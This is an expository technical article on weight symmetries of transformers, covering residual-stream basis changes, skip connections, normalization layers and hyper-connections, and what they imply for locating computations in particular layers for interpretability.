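# Weight symmetries of transformers and the layer in which a computation appears

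## Transformers, weight symmetries and three ways a computation can move

A weight symmetry of a neural network is a change to its weights that leaves its output the same on every input. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have many such symmetries, including rotating their internal vectors, scaling one matrix up and its neighbour down, and reordering their neurons. These symmetries matter for interpretability, which tries to explain trained networks by working out what their parts compute. Interpretability findings often have the form "layer 12 computes X". If different weights gave the same outputs but computed X in layer 13, the layer number would mostly describe the particular weights rather than the function they implement.

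### A transformer layer

A transformer language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a vector of d numbers, where the width d runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The embedding, a table E, gives each token its starting vector. Every layer then adds to these vectors twice, through an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on each token separately. The unembedding, a matrix U, turns each final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary.

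Write vectors as rows, so that matrices act from the right: xBC means that B acts on x first and C second. Stack the vectors of all tokens into a matrix X with one row per token and d columns. A layer of the common "pre-norm" design then computes

Y = X + Σᵢ Aᵢ Norm(X) Vᵢ Oᵢ

X′ = Y + φ(Norm(Y) W₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

and passes X′ to the next layer. After the last layer the scores are Norm(X′) U.

The sum in the attention block runs over its heads. Head i has a query matrix Qᵢ and a key matrix Kᵢ, which turn each normalized vector into two short vectors of dₕ numbers, where dₕ is often 64 or 128. The attention pattern is Aᵢ = softmax(Norm(X) Qᵢ (Norm(X) Kᵢ)ᵀ / √dₕ). Its entries are weights that set how much each token draws on the others. Softmax makes these weights positive and makes each row sum to one, and in language models a mask excludes later tokens. The value matrix Vᵢ determines what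 the head copies, and the output matrix Oᵢ maps the result back to width d.

In the MLP block, W₁ produces one number for each of typically 4d neurons. The activation function φ acts on each number separately. A simple choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. W₂ then maps the result back to width d. Many models use a gated variant, which multiplies the neurons' outputs elementwise by the output of a second input matrix.

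Norm stands for a normalization layer. RMSNorm divides each row by the root mean square of its entries. LayerNorm does the same after subtracting the row's mean. Both usually then multiply each coordinate by a learned number called the gain.

The standalone terms X and Y at the front of the two formulas are the skip connections, which carry the vectors past a block unchanged. The vector they carry through the network is called the residual stream. The read matrices, Qᵢ, Kᵢ, Vᵢ, W₁ and U, take the residual stream as input. The write matrices, Oᵢ and W₂, produce output that the network adds to the stream. The embedding table E is also a write matrix because it supplies the stream's first value. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, make the same distinction between input and output matrices and treat both kinds of block as one nonlinear operation between them,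 but they place the normalization after the addition. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) gives the two arrangements as X + f(Norm(X)) for pre-norm and Norm(X + f(X)) for post-norm. In pre-norm, normalization affects only the copy of the stream that enters a block, so the stream remains a running sum.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of transformers on that sum. They describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets all layers exchange information. Every block reads from the stream through one linear map and writes to it through another, so one can multiply an early layer's write matrix by a late layer's read matrix. The product, which they call virtual weights, gives the extent to which the late layer picks up what the early one wrote, however many layers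 lie between (they leave normalization aside here). The channel is also crowded, since halfway through a 50-layer model, the first 25 layers hold about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

Information stays in the stream until a later block cancels it. So if a researcher finds X in the stream after layer 12, X is available there, but an earlier layer, such as layer 3, may have computed it.

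### Weight symmetries and generic weights

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) define weight symmetries formally in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Let f(θ, x) be the output of a network with weights θ on input x. A transformation g of the weights is a symmetry if f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for all θ and x. They also discuss looser notions that preserve only the training loss, or only the outputs on some of the data. These are too weak for studying where a network computes a function, because they let the function change. Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, uses the physics term "gauge transformation" for the strict kind and stresses that the intermediate states can change, and typically do, while the output stays fixed.

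Two linear maps in sequence give the smallest example of a weight symmetry. Let B be the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and C the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The input x = (1, 1) goes to xB = (1, 3) and then to xBC = (4, 3). Let M be the invertible matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), whose inverse has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). If we replace B by BM, with rows (1, 3) and (0, 1), and C by M⁻¹C, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 1), the middle vector changes from (1, 3) to (1, 4), but the output is still (4, 3). The output stays the same for every input and any invertible M, because BM·M⁻¹C = BC.

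If M = B⁻¹, the first matrix becomes the identity, which leaves its input unchanged, and the second becomes BC, with rows (3, 2) and (1, 1), so the second step does the whole computation. In a chain of purely linear maps, then, the function alone does not determine which step does what.

Two weight settings can compute the same function even if no known symmetry relates them. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a single neuron ReLU(ax + b). When a = 0, it outputs zero everywhere for both b = 0 and b = −1, but reordering or rescaling cannot turn one setting into the other. Because of such cases, theorems in the field are usually stated for generic weights. A statement holds generically if it is true of all weight settings except a set of measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy it with probability one. Algebraists use a somewhat stricter definition,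 in which all the exceptions must satisfy a fixed set of nontrivial polynomial equations. Training is not a random draw, and a generic theorem does not establish whether a particular trained model is an exception.

### Why a nonlinearity can single out axes

Suppose a ReLU sits between the two matrices of the example and the input is x = (1, −3). Under the original weights, the middle vector is (1, −1), ReLU turns it into (1, 0), and the output is (1, 0). Under the altered weights, the middle vector is (1, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the output is (0, −1). The symmetry no longer holds because M mixes the two coordinates and ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so undoing M after the ReLU doesn't restore the original output.

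The general condition on M is that some invertible matrix M̃ satisfies φ(zM) = φ(z)M̃ for every vector z. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which matrices meet this condition for several activation functions. When φ is the identity, every invertible matrix does. For ReLU, only matrices that reorder the coordinates and multiply them by positive numbers do, and these map every coordinate axis onto a coordinate axis. The difference arises because an elementwise function is defined in terms of particular axes, while a linear map stays linear after any change of axes.

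A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that the architecture or training singles out, so that individual axes can carry meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives word embeddings as an example of a space without one. Applying a random invertible matrix to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that follow gives an identical model with different coordinates, so there is no reason to study the original axes. According to the 2021 framework, the architecture alone creates a privileged basis for the tokens, attention patterns and MLP neuron activations, but not for the residual stream, queries, keys or values.

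Some experiments support the link between elementwise functions and meaningful axes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports that in networks with activation functions built around a non-standard set of axes, internal representations clustered around those axes rather than the usual ones. Godfrey and colleagues counted how many units of image-recognition networks matched a recognizable concept, then rotated the axes and counted again. The count fell for a ResNet-50 with ReLU on its residual output, but not for two networks without an activation there. They offer this only as a possible justification for studying single neurons. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Axes can also become significant even when the architecture doesn't single them out. *Privileged bases in the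 transformer residual stream* reports that the stream's coordinates are arbitrary in theory but not in trained models.

When locating a computation, it also matters how many layers share a basis. A set of axes is layer-local if it belongs to only one layer. The neurons of the MLP in layer 12 are layer-local, since one can reorder them and adjust that layer's W₁, b₁ and W₂ to match without changing any other layer. All layers share the coordinates of the residual stream, so even a privileged basis for the stream would not be specific to layer 12. According to *ARO* (2026), rotating these coordinates requires applying the same rotation to the embeddings, all layers and the output head.

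### What "moving a computation" can mean

A change of coordinates is a weight symmetry that renames or mixes the entries of a vector and leaves each computation in its layer. For example, if we swap the first two coordinates of the residual stream in every read matrix, write matrix and gain vector, each neuron still receives the same number and fires in the same layer. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) defines all weight symmetries as changes to the coordinates of internal representations.

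A transfer of a factor moves a scale or a linear map from one weight matrix or gain vector to the next one on the same path. The standard example is the gain of a normalization layer, which Li and Shen multiply into the matrix that follows. The normalization then has no gain, and the network computes the same function as before. Another example is doubling W₁ and b₁ in a ReLU MLP and halving W₂. An operation can be both a transfer and a change of coordinates, as inserting M between B and C was, because "transfer" describes the change to the matrices and "change of coordinates" describes the change to the vector between them.

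Relocation, the strong sense of moving a computation, places a nonlinear unit (a neuron or an attention head) in a different layer while the network's output stays the same. To relocate a neuron from layer 12 to layer 13, we move its column of W₁, its bias and its row of W₂ from one MLP to the other. The neuron then receives the stream one layer later, including everything other blocks have added in between, and the attention block of layer 13 runs without the neuron's contribution. Whether the output stays the same depends on the values of the weights, whereas changes of coordinates and transfers of factors preserve it for any weights.

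The question to test is whether changes of coordinates and transfers of factors can ever combine to produce a relocation. They might, because choosing M = B⁻¹ moved a whole linear map from one step to the next. Much of a transformer is linear, and only its nonlinear parts could prevent such moves from being possible throughout the model.

Whether these changes undermine a claim that layer 12 computes X depends on the evidence for it. If the evidence is that coordinate 517 of the stream tracks X, a change of coordinates is enough to undermine it, because coordinate 517 holds something else in an equivalent model. If the evidence is that a certain matrix in layer 12 amplifies X, folding a gain into that matrix can change the finding without changing the model's function. Neither change affects a claim that a particular neuron in layer 12 detects X. That claim would be in doubt only if the computation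 could be relocated to another layer, or if neurons in several layers turned out to perform it jointly, which is known as cross-layer superposition. Even if relocation were possible, the claim would still be true of the weights being studied, but it would not hold for every network with the same function.

One early result suggests that skip connections make the location of a computation harder to change. *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn, 2026) covers residual networks whose activation function is a polynomial of degree at least five with generic coefficients. It proves that a generic setting of the weights is the only one, at that depth and width, that gives its function, so no unit could sit elsewhere without changing the function. In comparable networks without skip connections, one can at least permute the neurons of each layer.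 But the networks in the paper have no attention or normalization, and each block adds the outputs of its neurons directly to the stream, without a write matrix. A transformer has all three, and its write matrices alone make it possible to permute neurons again.

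## Changing the basis of the residual stream, and why the skip connection forces one basis on all layers

The derivation is simplest without the normalization layers, which restrict the choice of M. If we leave them out, only linear maps read from or write to the residual stream directly, so the stream is like the middle vector in the earlier two-matrix example, where M and M⁻¹ cancelled.

### One matrix for the whole network

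Without Norm, a layer's attention block reads X directly and its MLP block reads Y directly. Let M be any invertible d × d matrix. We multiply everything that writes to the stream by M on the right, so E becomes EM, Oᵢ becomes OᵢM, and W₂ and b₂ become W₂M and b₂M. We multiply every read matrix by M⁻¹ on the left, so Qᵢ becomes M⁻¹Qᵢ, and likewise for Kᵢ, Vᵢ, W₁ and U.

The stream now starts as XM instead of X. In the attention block, the queries are XM·M⁻¹Qᵢ = XQᵢ, and the keys and values are unchanged for the same reason. The attention pattern therefore stays the same, and head i adds AᵢXVᵢOᵢM, which is its old output times M. The skip connection contributes XM, so the sum is YM. In the MLP block, the neurons receive YM·M⁻¹W₁ + b₁ = YW₁ + b₁. Since φ acts on the same numbers, the block adds its old output times M, and the layer outputs X′M. The same argument applies to every later layer.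 After the last one, the unembedding computes X′M·M⁻¹U = X′U, which gives the original scores.

M doesn't have to be compatible with the activation function φ, because M⁻¹ cancels M before φ acts. Every neuron and head receives the same numbers as before, so this changes the coordinates without moving any computation to another layer.

The symmetry can still make a particular matrix look trivial. Suppose d neurons in layer 12 have linearly independent read vectors. If we make these vectors the columns of a matrix R and choose M = R, the new read vectors are the columns of M⁻¹R, which is the identity matrix. Each of these neurons then reads a single coordinate of the stream, and the matrices that write to the stream combine the coordinates instead. Because all layers share one M, we can do this for only one set of d neurons in the network.

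### A different matrix at each layer

Number the states of the stream x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, one after each block, and write F_ℓ for the block that turns x_ℓ into x_ℓ₊₁ = x_ℓ + F_ℓ(x_ℓ). Suppose we want state x_ℓ to appear as x_ℓM_ℓ, with a matrix of its own. The block's read matrices then need M_ℓ⁻¹ and its write matrices need M_ℓ₊₁. The block correctly produces F_ℓ(x_ℓ)M_ℓ₊₁, but the skip connection still delivers x_ℓM_ℓ. The sum is

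x_ℓM_ℓ + F_ℓ(x_ℓ)M_ℓ₊₁

whereas the next block expects (x_ℓ + F_ℓ(x_ℓ))M_ℓ₊₁. The two differ by x_ℓ(M_ℓ₊₁ − M_ℓ). To remove the difference, the skip path would have to multiply the stream by M_ℓ⁻¹M_ℓ₊₁. A plain skip connection multiplies it by the identity, so M_ℓ₊₁ must equal M_ℓ, and the same holds at every block. Strictly, the two matrices only have to agree on the directions that stream vectors actually take. A vocabulary much larger than d normally makes the embeddings span all d dimensions, which leaves no room for them to differ.

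Van Nierop reaches the same conclusion with normalization included, which limits M to rotations. He also shows that adding a matrix to each of a layer's two skip paths allows two independent choices of basis per layer. The added matrices introduce as many parameters as the added symmetry makes redundant, so he describes the standard transformer as a version in which the basis has already been chosen.

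Suppose a network without normalization has a fixed invertible matrix G on some skip path. Under a change of basis, G becomes M_ℓ⁻¹GM_ℓ₊₁, and choosing M_ℓ₊₁ = G⁻¹M_ℓ turns it into the identity. An invertible matrix on the skip path therefore gives more ways to parameterize the same functions but does not let the network compute new ones.

In a transformer without skip connections, the next block would receive only F_ℓ(x_ℓ)M_ℓ₊₁, and each M_ℓ could be chosen freely. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers of two blocks each, so its residual stream has 25 states, counting the embedding. With d = 768, one invertible matrix has 589,824 free entries, and 25 of them have about 14.7 million. With skip connections, only the first matrix can be chosen freely, and the other 24 must equal it.

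The same contrast appears in the simpler ReLU networks that Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) study in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*. In these networks the activation function acts directly on each layer's output, so the coordinates can only be reordered and rescaled by positive factors. Each hidden layer of a fully connected network has its own reordering and scales. When a block has an identity shortcut, its output must use the same reordering and scales as its input, and only the channels inside the block can be reordered and rescaled independently. They also prove that no other sufficiently regular transformation of the whole weight space preserves the function. Their theorem does not cover transformers, but the inner channels correspond to MLP neurons and the block outputs to the residual stream.

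The restriction is exact, but the error from violating it, x_ℓ(M_ℓ₊₁ − M_ℓ), is small if the stream carried by the skip connection is small compared with what the block adds. *ARO* makes this point for rotations and proposes separate rotations per layer in that case. In a test on a randomly initialized transformer with about one million parameters, a shared rotation left the predicted next-token distributions essentially unchanged, while independent rotations shifted them significantly. However, the test drew a new rotation for every weight matrix, which also breaks the match between matrices that read the same state, so the shift can't be attributed to the skip connections alone.

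### A two-layer example

One example is a network with a two-coordinate residual stream and two MLP layers, each containing one ReLU neuron without a bias. The starting vector is (1, 2). The first neuron has read vector (1, 1) and write vector (1, −1). The second has read vector (1, 2) and write vector (0, 1). The network's single output score is the sum of the two coordinates, so the unembedding is (1, 1).

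The first neuron receives 1 + 2 = 3 and adds 3·(1, −1), which changes the stream to (4, −1). The second neuron receives 4 − 2 = 2 and adds 2·(0, 1), which gives (4, 1) and a score of 5.

With the matrix M from the earlier example, whose rows are (1, 1) and (0, 1), the starting vector becomes (1, 3) and the write vectors become (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying the read vectors, as columns, by M⁻¹ turns them into (0, 1) and (−1, 2), and the unembedding becomes (0, 1). The second column of the table shows the result. In the third column, the first layer keeps its original coordinates and M applies only from the stream after layer 1 onwards. The fourth column repeats this attempt with two extra neurons, which the section on spare neurons explains.

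| | Original | M everywhere | M only after layer 1 | M only after layer 1, two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (1, 2) | (1, 3) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| First neuron | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Stream after layer 1 | (4, −1) | (4, 3) | (4, 2) | (4, 3) |
| Second neuron | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stream after layer 2 | (4, 1) | (4, 5) | (4, 2) | (4, 5) |
| Score | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Applying M everywhere changes the stream vectors but not both neurons' activations or the score. If M is applied only after layer 1, the first neuron writes in the new coordinates while the skip connection carries (1, 2) in the old ones. The stream is then (4, 2) instead of (4, 3), so the second neuron no longer fires and the score drops to 2.

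### What no change of basis can alter

In the example, the first neuron affects the second through the dot product of its write vector and the second neuron's read vector, (1, −1)·(1, 2) = −1. The starting vector alone would give the second neuron an input of 5. The first neuron outputs 3, which lowers that input by 3, to 2. In the new basis, the dot product is still (1, 0)·(−1, 2) = −1.

In general, a write vector w becomes wM and a read vector r becomes M⁻¹r, so their product stays the same, since wM·M⁻¹r = wr. Every entry of the virtual weights that Elhage and colleagues defined is such a product, so virtual weights don't depend on the basis. Neither does a neuron's direct effect on a token's score, which is the product of the neuron's write vector and a column of U. But M can change the length of a write vector, the angle between two write vectors and the value of any single coordinate.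 A claim that two neurons in different layers write in similar directions therefore depends on the basis unless M must preserve angles.

The products also show why there is only one basis. Because of the skip connections, every read matrix acts directly on the embedding's output, and the unembedding receives the output of every write matrix directly. Suppose E and U both have rank d, and we want new matrices that preserve every product of an earlier write with a later read. To preserve EU, the new embedding must be EM and the new unembedding M⁻¹U, for some invertible M. Each read matrix R must then become M⁻¹R to preserve ER, and each write matrix W must become WM to preserve WU. The same M therefore applies at every layer. Without skip connections, only the products of neighbouring blocks matter, so each M_ℓ can be chosen freely.

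### Supplying the missing map with spare neurons

The argument so far assumes that the skip path has to supply the factor M_ℓ⁻¹M_ℓ₊₁. A block could also add the missing term to the stream itself, if it could compute a linear function of its input. An MLP with ReLU neurons can, because

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z

for every number z. If z is positive, the first term supplies it, and if z is negative, the second does. The same identity holds for GELU and SiLU, smooth alternatives to ReLU that many language models use.

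Let D = M_ℓ⁻¹M_ℓ₊₁ − I, so that multiplying the current stream x_ℓM_ℓ by D gives the missing term x_ℓ(M_ℓ₊₁ − M_ℓ). If D has rank r, it factors into a d × r matrix P and an r × d matrix R. We add r neurons whose input weights are the columns of P and whose output weights are the corresponding rows of R, and another r neurons with the negatives of these weights. Together they add x_ℓM_ℓPR = x_ℓM_ℓD to the stream.

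In the numerical example, D = M − I has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), so its rank is one. Two extra neurons in layer 1, with read vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and write vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1), add the first coordinate to the second. For the starting vector (1, 2) they add (0, 1), which corrects (4, 2) to (4, 3). The score is again 5 (fourth column of the table).

An arbitrary change of basis can have rank d, in which case it needs 2d spare neurons, half of the 4d in a typical MLP. If z never falls below some value −c, one neuron per dimension is enough, because ReLU(z + c) − c = z. Either way, the new basis can start only after an MLP block. An attention head could apply an exact linear map to the current token only if it gave all other tokens zero weight, but softmax always gives some weight to every token the mask allows.

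Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities*, compare two kinds of transformer without normalization. One has plain skip connections, and the other has a trainable matrix W, which they call a transition matrix, on the skip path of each layer. They state that a transformer with plain skip connections can compute any function that one with transition matrices can, with at most twice the width, four times the depth and no more heads. Their construction replaces each layer with four layers. The first widens the stream from x to (x, 0). The second uses ReLU pairs to write xW into the empty half. The third runs the original attention and MLP, with attention reading the first half and all results going into the second half. The fourth keeps only the second half.

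Their proof has a gap, because the widening and the final step rely on a lemma that uses non-identity matrices on the skip path. We can close the gap by padding the embeddings with zeros at the start and, after each original layer, using ReLU pairs to subtract x from the half that holds it. The two halves then swap roles for the next layer. This takes three layers for each original one and stays within their bounds. The construction is only necessary when W is not invertible and so erases part of the stream, because a change of basis can absorb an invertible W without making the network larger.

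Spare neurons therefore allow each layer its own basis, but this is not a weight symmetry. A symmetry has to work for all weights, and this construction needs neurons that contribute nothing, which occur only on a measure-zero set of weights. It is therefore compatible with uniqueness theorems for generic weights, such as the one for polynomial residual networks. The construction also keeps the original nonlinear computations in order, because the original neurons and heads receive the same numbers in the same order and the extra neurons only translate between coordinate systems. If the translation takes extra layers, only the layer numbers of the original computations change.

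### Why normalized inputs block the construction

In a pre-norm transformer, the MLP receives Norm(Y), while the skip connection carries Y itself. RMSNorm without a gain maps y and 2y to the same vector, so any function of Norm(y) has the same value for both. The missing term yD doubles when y doubles, so the MLP can't supply it for all vectors y, however many spare neurons it has.

Suppose that layer 1 of the example normalizes its input by dividing it by its root mean square. Both (1, 2) and (2, 4) then become about (0.63, 1.26), so the two extra neurons add about (0, 0.63) in both cases. The correct additions are (0, 1) for the first vector and (0, 2) for the second.

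Some conditions would weaken this obstruction. If all stream vectors at some point had the same length, a constant factor would correct the error. If one coordinate of the stream always held the value 1, its normalized value would determine the vector's length, and an MLP could approximate the missing term by dividing by that value. This would take many neurons and would not be exact in general. The obstruction is specific to pre-norm models. In post-norm models, the block and the skip path receive the same vector, so ReLU pairs in the MLP can supply the exact term, but the normalization after the sum restricts which matrices M are possible. SliceGPT (Ashkboos et al.) avoids the problem by explicitly putting the missing matrix on the skip path.

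A block with a plain skip also has no other way to compensate while its coordinates stay fixed. Shen (2023) notes in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* that two layers of the form x + F(x) compute the same function only if their F parts do.

### Learned mixing on the skip path

Some recent architectures replace the plain skip connection with a learned one, which could in principle bring back a separate basis for each layer. The best-known family is hyper-connections. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describe the design and propose a constrained version. The model keeps n parallel streams for each token, typically four, which form an n × d array Z. A block computes

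Z′ = HZ + pᵀF(qZ)

where the row vector q combines the streams into one input for the block, p distributes the block's output over the streams, and the n × n matrix H mixes the streams on the skip path. These coefficients are partly fixed and partly computed from the current token's streams. In their ablation, learning H accounted for 0.022 of the total 0.027 reduction in loss.

H multiplies Z from the left, while a change of coordinates multiplies it from the right. *mHC-SSM* (2026), which applies the idea to another type of language model, writes the mixing as a weighted sum of whole stream vectors, so coordinate 5 of the new streams depends only on coordinate 5 of the old ones. To change the basis from M_ℓ to M_ℓ₊₁, a new mixing matrix H̃ would have to satisfy H̃ZM_ℓ = HZM_ℓ₊₁ for every Z. For nonzero H, this is possible only if M_ℓ₊₁ = cM_ℓ and H̃ = cH for some scalar c. Unconstrained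 hyper-connections therefore add only one scale factor per block to the choice of basis for the d coordinates.

The constrained version removes that factor too. Xie and colleagues found that repeated multiplication by unconstrained H matrices amplified signals by up to about 3,000 times in a 27-billion-parameter model. Their method, mHC, makes H doubly stochastic, meaning its entries are non-negative and every row and column sums to one. Multiplying H by any c other than 1 would break this condition. With a single stream, H is the number 1, so the skip connection is a plain one again.

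Hyper-connections add a freedom in the stream index. If H, p and q are fixed numbers, we can replace Z by S_ℓZ, with a different invertible n × n matrix S_ℓ at each point between blocks, and adjust H, p and q to match. A plain skip connection rules out this per-layer freedom, but here it applies only to the four streams, not to the d coordinates inside them. Most choices of S_ℓ would violate the doubly stochastic condition. Reordering the streams always preserves it, so at least the 4! = 24 orderings remain available at each point. *cmHC* (2026) describes a variant, mHC-lite, that builds H directly as a weighted average of all n! reordering matrices.

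Trained models use little of the available mixing. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) found that the learned H matrices of a 43-layer model deviate from the identity by an average of 0.046 in layers 0 to 21 and 0.009 in layers 22 to 42. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) reports near-identity matrices for mHC, mHC-lite and a third variant. Relabelling the streams between two blocks would turn a near-identity H into one close to a permutation matrix, but each stream would still pass through largely unmixed.

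Another design, used in *Limite 1B* (2026), mixes states from different depths. The input to each of layers 24 and 47 is a linear combination of the initial embedding, a state from about halfway through the preceding layers and the current state, with weights that depend on the token. This sum makes sense only if all three states use the same coordinates, so the connections directly require distant layers to share a basis and give them no additional freedom to change it.

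None of these designs puts a general d × d matrix on the skip path, so their layers still share one basis for the d coordinates, apart from the scale factor in unconstrained hyper-connections. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single residual stream and do not carry over directly to these designs. Because streams can be reordered between blocks, stream 2 in layer 12 corresponds to stream 2 in layer 13 only through the H matrix that connects them.

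## What normalization layers allow: rotations, sign flips and gains

Without normalization, we can multiply the residual stream by any invertible matrix M, as long as every layer uses the same M. In a pre-norm transformer, a normalization layer sits between the stream and every block that reads it. This layer divides a vector by a measure of the vector's size, a nonlinear operation that can stop M⁻¹ in a read matrix from cancelling M in the stream.

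### Which maps pass through RMSNorm

RMSNorm without a gain computes

Norm(x) = x / √(mean(x²) + ε)

where mean(x²) is the average of the squared entries and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An orthogonal map is a linear map that preserves lengths and angles, in other words a rotation or a reflection. If M is orthogonal, xM has the same length as x and therefore the same mean square, so Norm(xM) = Norm(x)M. The normalized vector reaches the read matrix in the new coordinates, and M⁻¹ cancels M as before. Ashkboos and colleagues built SliceGPT on this property.

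Multiplying the whole stream by a positive number g also works because Norm(gx) equals Norm(x), apart from the effect of ε. Li and Shen combine this scaling with an orthogonal matrix G. They multiply everything that writes to the stream by gG, and multiply the read matrices by G⁻¹ alone because normalization has already removed g. The skip connections again require the same g and G at every layer. The match would be exact if we also multiplied ε by g². With ε unchanged, the difference is tiny unless the entries of the stream are close to zero.

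No other linear map works for every x, at least if we ignore ε. Suppose some matrix M̃ satisfies Norm(xM) = Norm(x)M̃ for every x. The outputs of Norm are exactly the vectors of length √d, so M̃ must map vectors of this length to vectors of the same length, which makes it orthogonal. Norm also leaves a vector's direction unchanged, so xM and xM̃ must point the same way for every x, which requires M = gM̃ for some positive number g.

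The matrix M from the earlier examples, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), fails this test. M maps (1, 0) to (1, 1). Norm turns (1, 0) into (1.41, 0) and leaves (1, 1) unchanged, so the first row of M̃ would have to be (0.71, 0.71). M leaves (0, 1) unchanged, so the second row would have to be (0, 1). For x = (1, 1), these rows give (0.71, 1.71), but the correct value is Norm(1, 2) = (0.63, 1.26).

For d = 768, an orthogonal matrix and a scale together have 294,529 free parameters, about half as many as an invertible matrix. The remaining maps all preserve angles, so the angle between the write vectors of two neurons no longer depends on the choice of basis, even if the neurons are in different layers.

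### Folding a gain into the next matrix

Let γ be the vector of gains of an RMSNorm, and diag(γ) the diagonal matrix of these gains. A read matrix W maps its input Norm(x)diag(γ) to Norm(x)diag(γ)W. We fold the gains into W by storing diag(γ)W as the new read matrix and setting all gains to 1.

This transfer keeps each gain in its layer. The gain before an attention block moves into that block's query, key and value matrices, and the gain before an MLP moves into its W₁. We can't move a gain backwards into the write matrices of earlier layers, because that would also change the stream that the skip connections carry to all the other blocks.

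Folding changes the entries of a weight matrix. With gains (2, 1), a neuron with read vector (1, 1) responds twice as strongly to the first normalized coordinate as to the second. After folding, its read vector is (2, 1) and both gains are 1. Folding can therefore change the angle between two neurons' read vectors, although it doesn't change what either neuron computes.

### Rotating with the gains left in place

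If we rotate the stream without folding the gains, a new set of gains must turn the normalized and rotated vector Norm(x)M into Norm(x)diag(γ)M, the old result in the new coordinates. The table shows the calculation for the vector h = (3, 4) with gains (2, 1), under rotations by 90 and 45 degrees.

| | No rotation | 90 degrees | 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream vector | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) | (−0.71, 4.95) |
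| After division by the root mean square | (0.85, 1.13) | (−1.13, 0.85) | (−0.20, 1.40) |
| Required result after the gains | (1.70, 1.13) | (−1.13, 1.70) | (0.40, 2.00) |
| Gains that produce it | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (−2, 1.43), for this vector only |

The 90-degree rotation moves each axis onto the other and reverses one of them. Swapping the two gains is enough to compensate for every vector. The gains don't change sign, because the stream vector already includes the minus sign.

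The 45-degree rotation mixes the two coordinates, so no single pair of gains works for every vector. For h = (3, 4), gains of −2 and 1.43 after the rotation give the right result, but (4, 3) would need gains of 5 and 1.57. The operation that works for all vectors is Mᵀdiag(γ)M, where Mᵀ is the transpose of M. In this example, it is the matrix with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). A gain vector cannot represent this matrix because the off-diagonal entries are not zero.

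The gains can be folded into a read matrix. After folding, the neuron from the previous example has read vector (2, 1) and receives 2 × 0.85 + 1 × 1.13 = 2.83. Rotating both the read vector and the input by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 2.12) and (−0.20, 1.40), and the neuron still receives −0.20 × 0.71 + 1.40 × 2.12 = 2.83.

Sweeney (2026) proves the general result in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, a single-author preprint from a company called Sideplane AI. A signed permutation reorders the coordinates and may flip their signs, without mixing them. There are 2ᵈd! signed permutations in d dimensions, or 8 for d = 2. They always pass through an RMSNorm with gains. If the gains distinguish all coordinates, no other orthogonal map does, because Mᵀdiag(γ)M has to be diagonal for every normalization layer at once.

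Two coordinates can mix only if their gains are equal in every one of these layers. Sweeney checked this condition on the stored gains of five public models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and SmolLM2-360M, and one version of TinyLlama-1.1B. In some of them, many coordinates had equal gains within a single layer. In one normalization layer of Llama-3.2-1B, for example, 345 of the 2,048 coordinates had exactly the same gain. But no pair of coordinates in any of the five models had equal gains in all layers.

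The theorem covers only changes that leave the gains in place. The same architecture also allows every gain to be 1, so folding the gains into the next weight matrices and then rotating the stream by 45 degrees gives different weights with the same outputs. Distinct gains therefore do not tie the function to a particular set of axes. The gains do matter for anything stored coordinate by coordinate, such as a list of the ten most important coordinates, because a general rotation would spread each coordinate over the whole stream. Individual coordinates can still stand out in trained models for other reasons, such as unusually large values.

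### LayerNorm

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, so the signs of the coordinates can't be flipped independently. For h = (3, 4), the mean is 3.5 and the result is (−1, 1). Flipping the sign of the first coordinate gives (−3, 4), which has mean 0.5. The result is again (−1, 1), but it should be (1, 1). Flipping both signs works, since (−3, −4) gives (1, −1). Sweeney shows that, with distinct gains left in place, LayerNorm allows any permutation of the coordinates and one sign flip for all of them together. The overall flip also has to reverse the sign of the offset β, a learned vector that LayerNorm adds at the end.

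As with RMSNorm, the restriction is weaker once we rewrite the network. Ashkboos and colleagues turn LayerNorm into RMSNorm by moving its linear parts into the neighbouring matrices:

1. Let C be the matrix that subtracts the mean from a vector, so that xC has mean zero. Multiply the embedding table and every write matrix, with its bias, by C on the right. The stream is a sum of their outputs, so it now always has mean zero.
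2. The mean subtraction in each LayerNorm then has no effect, and what remains is RMSNorm with a gain and an offset.
3. Fold the gain into the next read matrix W and add βW to that matrix's bias.

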